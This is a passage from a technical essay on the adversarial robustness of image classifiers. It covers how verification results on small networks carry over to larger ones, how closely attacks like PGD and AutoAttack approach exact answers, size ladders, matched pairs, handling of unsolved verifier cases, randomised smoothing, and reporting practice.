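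Small differences are much less dependable. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published network, theirs reached 59.92% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the original paper had reported 63.58% for the same design and recipe. That 3.7-point gap is larger than many reported improvements. The same study found that the choice of loss mattered a lot without synthetic images and much less with them, so a ranking of losses on a small training set may disappear on a larger one.

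Network size can also change which version of a defence is best. *Dithering Defense* redraws each picture with only a few brightness levels before passing it to the model. For the smallest of the three DINOv2 models, the best compromise between ordinary and attacked performance used ten levels followed by a blur. For the largest, it used three levels and no blur. Adding a blur to the three-level version lowered the largest model's score under attack from 88.85% to 83.18% on a task of finding matching pictures. Even if an exact comparison had been possible on the smallest model, it would have led to the wrong setting for the largest.

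Changing the dataset can also reverse a ranking. In the CTBench comparison, the certified network was more robust than the PGD one on MNIST at 0.3, but adversarial training appeared to do better on CIFAR-10. A proved advantage on a small network is therefore good evidence about a large one only if the margin is wide and the reason for the advantage also applies to the larger problem.

### Will attacks stay close to the exact answer?

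The best evidence on attacks from exact measurements comes from Marro and Lombardi's *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023). They ran six attacks plus random noise on about 2,250 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and kept the closest adversarial example for each image. They then used Tjeng and colleagues' verifier to find the true smallest distance to an adversarial example. The 18 networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters and used ordinary training, PGD training, or PGD training with the ReLU-stability loss and pruning.

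On average, the attacks overestimated the distance by 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 12% that Carlini and colleagues found for a single attack. A straight line fitted to the attack distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the true distances, so a simple correction would remove much of the remaining error on these networks.

These figures exclude the images for which the verifier did not find the exact distance, about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. Attacks may do worse on those images. The CIFAR-10 networks were also weak classifiers, with at most 56% accuracy even after ordinary training. Marro and Lombardi say their results may not hold for other data or defences.

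The error could be greater in a larger network, partly because such a network can have more unstable units and so more places where an attack gets stuck. Mądry and colleagues looked for such places by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all similar, which they took as evidence that no attack of this type would do much better. But Carlini and colleagues found that random starting points helped little on their small network, even where the verifier had proved that a closer adversarial example existed. The attack reached that example only after a small step in the right direction. Agreement among random starts is therefore weak evidence that an attack has found the worst case. The errors also tended to occur on the same images. For one image of a 9, the closest adversarial example was 21% to 47% nearer than the one the attack found, depending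 on the target digit.

On large networks, attacks can overestimate robustness by much more. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tested CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, at a radius of 1/255. CLIP's average accuracy was 17.38% under ten steps of PGD but only 1.74% under AutoAttack. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that attacks on CLIP models are also significantly stronger in 32-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit.

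A weak attack can also make a larger network look more robust than a smaller one when it is not. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) compared three sizes of one design. The largest network's accuracy was 52.22% under ten steps of PGD, higher than the middle one's, but a stronger evaluation reduced it to 43.78%, below the middle one's. When the researchers retrained the largest network using a two-step attack, its accuracy rose to 47.60%, above the middle one's.

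The gap was smaller for Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, whose accuracy was only about one point higher under 40 steps of PGD than under AutoAttack. Training probably explains the difference more than size does, since the original CLIP had no adversarial training. But comparing two attacks gives only a lower bound on the weaker one's error, and it remains unknown how far AutoAttack's result is from the exact robust accuracy on a network of this size.

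## How can a small-network finding be tested where no solver can finish?

Nobody can compute the exact robust accuracy of a large image classifier, but a finding from small networks usually has consequences that researchers can check without that number. For example, if one training method beats another on small networks, its lead should persist as the networks grow.

### Size ladders

In a size ladder, researchers use the same recipe to train networks of increasing size and measure each network's robustness as exactly as they can. Before training the next network, they write down the robust accuracy they expect. After training it, they check whether their prediction falls between the accuracy they can prove and the accuracy they measure under attack.

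In a hypothetical example, a verifier finishes on every image for networks trained with two methods at three widths. Widening the networks adds 3 points and then 2, so the researchers predict a gain of 1 point at a fourth width.

| Width | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 2 | 43% | 48% |
| 4 | 45% | 50% |
| 8, predicted | 46% | 51% |
| 8, first possible outcome | 43–48% | 49–55% |
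| 8, second possible outcome | 30–50% | 25–57% |

In the first outcome the ranking holds, because B's lowest possible accuracy is above A's highest. B leads by 1 to 12 points, which fits the predicted lead of 5. In the second outcome B could be anywhere from 25 points behind A to 27 points ahead. The prediction fits this result too, but so would almost any other prediction. Researchers should therefore also decide in advance how wide an interval would make the test worthless.

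No one appears to have published a series of tests on increasingly large networks in which researchers predicted the result for the next size in advance. Ladner and colleagues report results for something like two steps of such a series. For a competition benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained seven-layer networks with MTL-IBP at a standard and a larger width. The verifier α,β-CROWN then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The first number in each range below counts every timeout as vulnerable, and the second counts every timeout as robust.

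| Setting | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, wide | True robust accuracy, standard | True robust accuracy, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 83.54% | 85.37% | 66.04–72.62% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 57.19% | 57.74% | 35.49–36.83% | 34.60–35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 41.21% | 41.89% | 27.81–30.17% | 28.35–32.36% |

At 2/255, either network could be more robust. The wide network's proved accuracy is almost six points lower, but its range contains the standard network's entire range. At 8/255, the standard network is probably slightly more robust. The wide network could match it only if at least 89 of its 132 unsolved images were robust, and it would need more if any of the standard network's 134 unsolved images were robust too.

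*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) also uses networks of two sizes trained with the same scheme, with about 24,600 and 230,000 hidden units. They differ in both depth and width, so a difference in robustness between them could be due to either or both.

It is also unclear what counts as the same recipe at two sizes. If the training settings stay fixed, a large network may do worse only because the settings suited the small one. Kaulen and colleagues address a similar problem in comparing training methods by giving each method the same budget for an automated search of settings. A ladder could use one such search per size. To save time, however, their search scores settings by what a fast incomplete verifier can prove. That may favour networks that are easy to verify, which is the bias the ladder is meant to detect.

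Some networks are built with a limit on how fast their scores can change as the input changes, so certifying them takes little compute at any size. If changing the input by a distance d can alter the margin by at most L·d, an input with margin m has no adversarial example within a distance of m/L. *LipNeXt* (2026) applies this approach to models with up to a billion parameters. As the models grew on a fixed dataset, accuracy on unaltered images kept rising but proved accuracy began to fall. The researchers attribute the fall to overfitting and added synthetic training images to correct it. Tests limited to the smaller models could have missed the fall in proved accuracy. The certificates cover only networks built with such a limit, so, like certified training, they give only indirect evidence about ordinary networks.

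### Matched pairs

The lower steps of a ladder often contain networks designed to be verifiable, so with a ladder alone, researchers can mistake the effect of that design for an effect of size. To separate the two, they can train a matched pair of networks with the same architecture, data and random seed, one with a verifiability constraint and one without, and run the same strong attack on both. Xiao and colleagues' networks with and without the stability loss are such pairs, and Liu and colleagues made similar comparisons on several architectures.

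A pair shows with certainty that the constraint made a network more robust when the constrained network's proved accuracy exceeds the unconstrained network's attacked accuracy, as in Jia and Rinard's binarised CIFAR-10 pair. To show with certainty that the constraint did harm, researchers would need many proofs for the unconstrained network, which they can't get. They have to rely on attacked accuracy instead, and attacks may overstate the unconstrained network's robustness more than the constrained network's. If an attack overstates robustness by 1 point on the constrained network and 5 points on the unconstrained one, two equally robust networks will appear to differ by 4 points.

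Each comparison also needs several pairs of networks, because two networks that share a seed start with the same weights, but their weights soon diverge under different losses. Le and Cao's copies of one MNIST network had a standard deviation of up to 28.9 points. If both members of a pair varied independently by that much, the average difference over ten pairs would have a standard error of about 13 points. On their pictures of Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, which would give a standard error of 2 to 5 points. Attacked accuracy may vary less, since it doesn't depend on whether a verifier finishes.

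To learn about large networks, researchers can repeat the design at several sizes. Attacks run at every size, so researchers can use them to check whether the constraint's apparent effect grows, shrinks or stays the same beyond the solver's limit. The CORA benchmark, which the competition uses to test how fast verifiers are, has some of the material for a first step. It contains one architecture, with seven layers of 250 units, trained in three ways on each of three datasets.

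### Networks with known answers

In another kind of pair, the two networks compute the same function but differ in how hard they are to verify. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* describes a program, ReluSplitter, that produces such pairs by making stable units unstable. A simple identity shows that this is possible. If a unit's sum z lies between 1 and 3, the unit is always on. But for every z,

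ReLU(z) = ReLU(2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)),

and both inner units on the right are unstable. The output is the same, so any fall in proved accuracy comes entirely from the verifier.

Researchers could use these pairs to measure selection directly. They could take a small network for which a verifier has settled every image, make the network harder to verify, and see which images the verifier no longer finishes. The answers for those images are already known from the original network, so they would show whether the unfinished images are more or less robust than the rest.

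Other networks have known answers by construction. One design in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* passes each pixel x through

c + ReLU(l − x) + ReLU(x − u),

which equals the constant c whenever x is between l and u. If that range includes every allowed value, the rest of the network always receives the same input, so it can be as large as the researchers like without affecting robustness. Another design uses pairs of unstable units in which at least one unit is always on. With ten minutes per case, PyRAT proved all 14 of these cases robust, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2. All 14 were equally certain to be robust, so the timeouts reflected only the limits of the tools.

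*SoundnessBench* tests for the opposite error. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's version includes cases with planted counterexamples that are hard for PGD to find. A verifier that reports such a case as robust is wrong. Constructed networks can expose faults in verifiers and attacks at sizes where nothing else can, but they are too artificial to show how often those faults occur on trained networks.

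### Counting the unsolved cases

When a verifier finishes on only some images, the safest summary is a range, found by counting the unfinished images first as robust and then as not robust, as in the table of standard and wide networks. This range can be wide even for small networks. In one set of aircraft-taxiing tests in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, 8.6% of cases timed out on average, so counting them both ways would give an average range of 8.6 percentage points.

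A second verifier can narrow the range. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) ran a fast incomplete verifier first, then tried the remaining images with a slower one that has tighter bounds. On one MNIST network, the fast method alone proved 14% of images robust and the slow one 22%, but together they proved 36%. Since 36 is the sum of 14 and 22, the two methods seem to have proved different images robust. The slow method should in principle have proved everything the fast one did, but it often failed to converge. At most 48% of images could be robust, so the combination narrowed the range from 22–48% to 36–48%. It also cut the running time from 156 to 72 minutes.

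Reweighting is meant to give a single estimate instead of a range. Each settled image gets a weight of 1/π, where π is the chance that the verifier settles an image of its kind. Suppose a test set has 60 easy images and 40 hard ones. The verifier settles all the easy images and finds 54 robust. It settles ten of the hard images and finds four robust. Ignoring the other 30 gives a robust accuracy of 58/70, or 83%. With reweighting, each settled hard image counts four times, so the estimate is (54 + 4 × 4)/100, or 70%. Counting the 30 unsettled images as all non-robust, then as all robust, gives a range of 58% to 88%.

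The 70% estimate is correct only if the unsolved hard images are like the settled ones. That is doubtful, because attacks often find vulnerable images quickly, whereas confirming that an image is robust requires a full proof. If an attack had already found every vulnerable image, all 30 unsolved ones would be robust, the true figure would be 88%, and reweighting would have made the error larger.

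Reweighting is more reliable when researchers set each case's chance of selection themselves. Kaulen's benchmark contains ten test cases per network, three of them chosen at random from the timeouts. For the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, those three cases represent 1,433 timeouts, so each should count about 478 times in an estimate for the whole test set. If a better verifier settled all three, the estimate would be valid but very imprecise.

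Weighting cannot correct the bias when the chance of being solved is zero. If the verifier had settled none of the 40 hard images, their weight would be 1/0, and there would be no results to apply it to. The data would be the same whether all 40 were robust or none were, so the true figure could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. This is Degtiar and Rose's positivity condition again, applied to images instead of whole networks.

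### Methods that answer a different question

Some methods do reach large networks, but what they guarantee is not the true robust accuracy of the original network.

**Randomised smoothing** replaces the network with a new classifier. It adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network predicts the top class with probability at least p, where p is above one half. According to the standard theorem, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, the smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change within a distance of

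R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The probability has to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. It says nothing about the original network without noise.

The distance is also measured differently, as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes instead of the largest change to any pixel. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by the same amount reaches this distance with a change of only 0.2/255 per value. Smoothing does make ladders possible on large images, and *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) compares the certified accuracy of three model sizes on ImageNet.

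**Estimates of failure probability** test the original network, but under random input changes. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates how likely a random allowed input is to violate a property. The program draws random inputs, keeps the 10% closest to a violation, makes randomly altered copies of those, and repeats. Each round divides the estimated probability by ten, so the program can measure very rare failures. Any violation it finds is a genuine counterexample. If it finds none before the estimate falls below a preset threshold, it reports a probability of zero, but this does not prove that no violation exists.

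Webb and colleagues first checked the method on a small network with six inputs, for which formal verification had settled 500 properties. The method found a counterexample for all 172 properties that had one and estimated a failure probability of zero for the other 328. Ordinary random sampling with ten billion inputs missed eight of the 172. They then applied the method to a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, where it agreed with random sampling whenever failures were common enough to compare the two.

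Checking a method against exact answers before using it on a larger network is sensible, but a check with six inputs may not hold for thousands. Suppose an attack on an MNIST image succeeds only if all 784 pixels change in the right direction. A random change does this with a probability of about 10⁻²³⁶. In one of Webb and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the program treated probabilities below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ as zero, so it would report zero here even though an attacker could easily find the change. They acknowledge that their measure may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary.

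**Probabilistic reachability** computes a set that should contain nearly all of a network's outputs. Tumlin and colleagues fit a simpler model to the network and use 9,230 random inputs to determine how much to enlarge the simpler model's output set. With at least 99.9% confidence, a new random input has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the enlarged set. They tested three properties of an object detector, TinyYOLO, at a radius of 1/255. For each property, the set contained no unsafe output and the check took about two minutes.

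Up to one in a thousand random inputs could still be unsafe under this guarantee, and an attacker would look for those. Drawing 6,905 random inputs without finding an unsafe one would support the same claim about a single property, but researchers who compute a set can check other properties against it too.

### What to report

Some of the selection in exact studies would be visible if researchers published a little more about how they chose and measured their networks:

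- **Networks and settings fixed in advance.** Researchers should choose the networks, images, radii and time limit before running the verifier, and list every network they later drop, with the reason, as Bosman and colleagues did.
- **Three outcomes.** Separate counts of proved, vulnerable and unsolved images let readers calculate the full range for themselves. Proved accuracy alone hides whether a low figure reflects a fragile network or a slow verifier.
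- **Training method.** This should include how the researchers chose the settings and whether a verifier guided the choice. Maleki and colleagues point out that proved accuracy can fall simply because the verifier uses a different kind of bound from the one used in training.
- **Unstable units.** The count should come with the method used to obtain it, since looser bounds produce higher counts. It is also not enough alone. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, the share of unstable units had little effect on timeouts when the margin depended on only a few inputs. The paper measures this dependence by dividing the square of the sum of the slopes' absolute values by the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if one pixel matters and r if r pixels matter equally.
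- **Unsolved images by group.** Useful groups include the image's class, its margin before any change, and the network's training method. If a verifier leaves 5% of images unsolved overall but 40% of one class, its results say little about that class.
- **Several seeds.** Le and Cao ask for confidence intervals, which require more than one trained copy of each network. Researchers should also publish the unsolved share for every copy.
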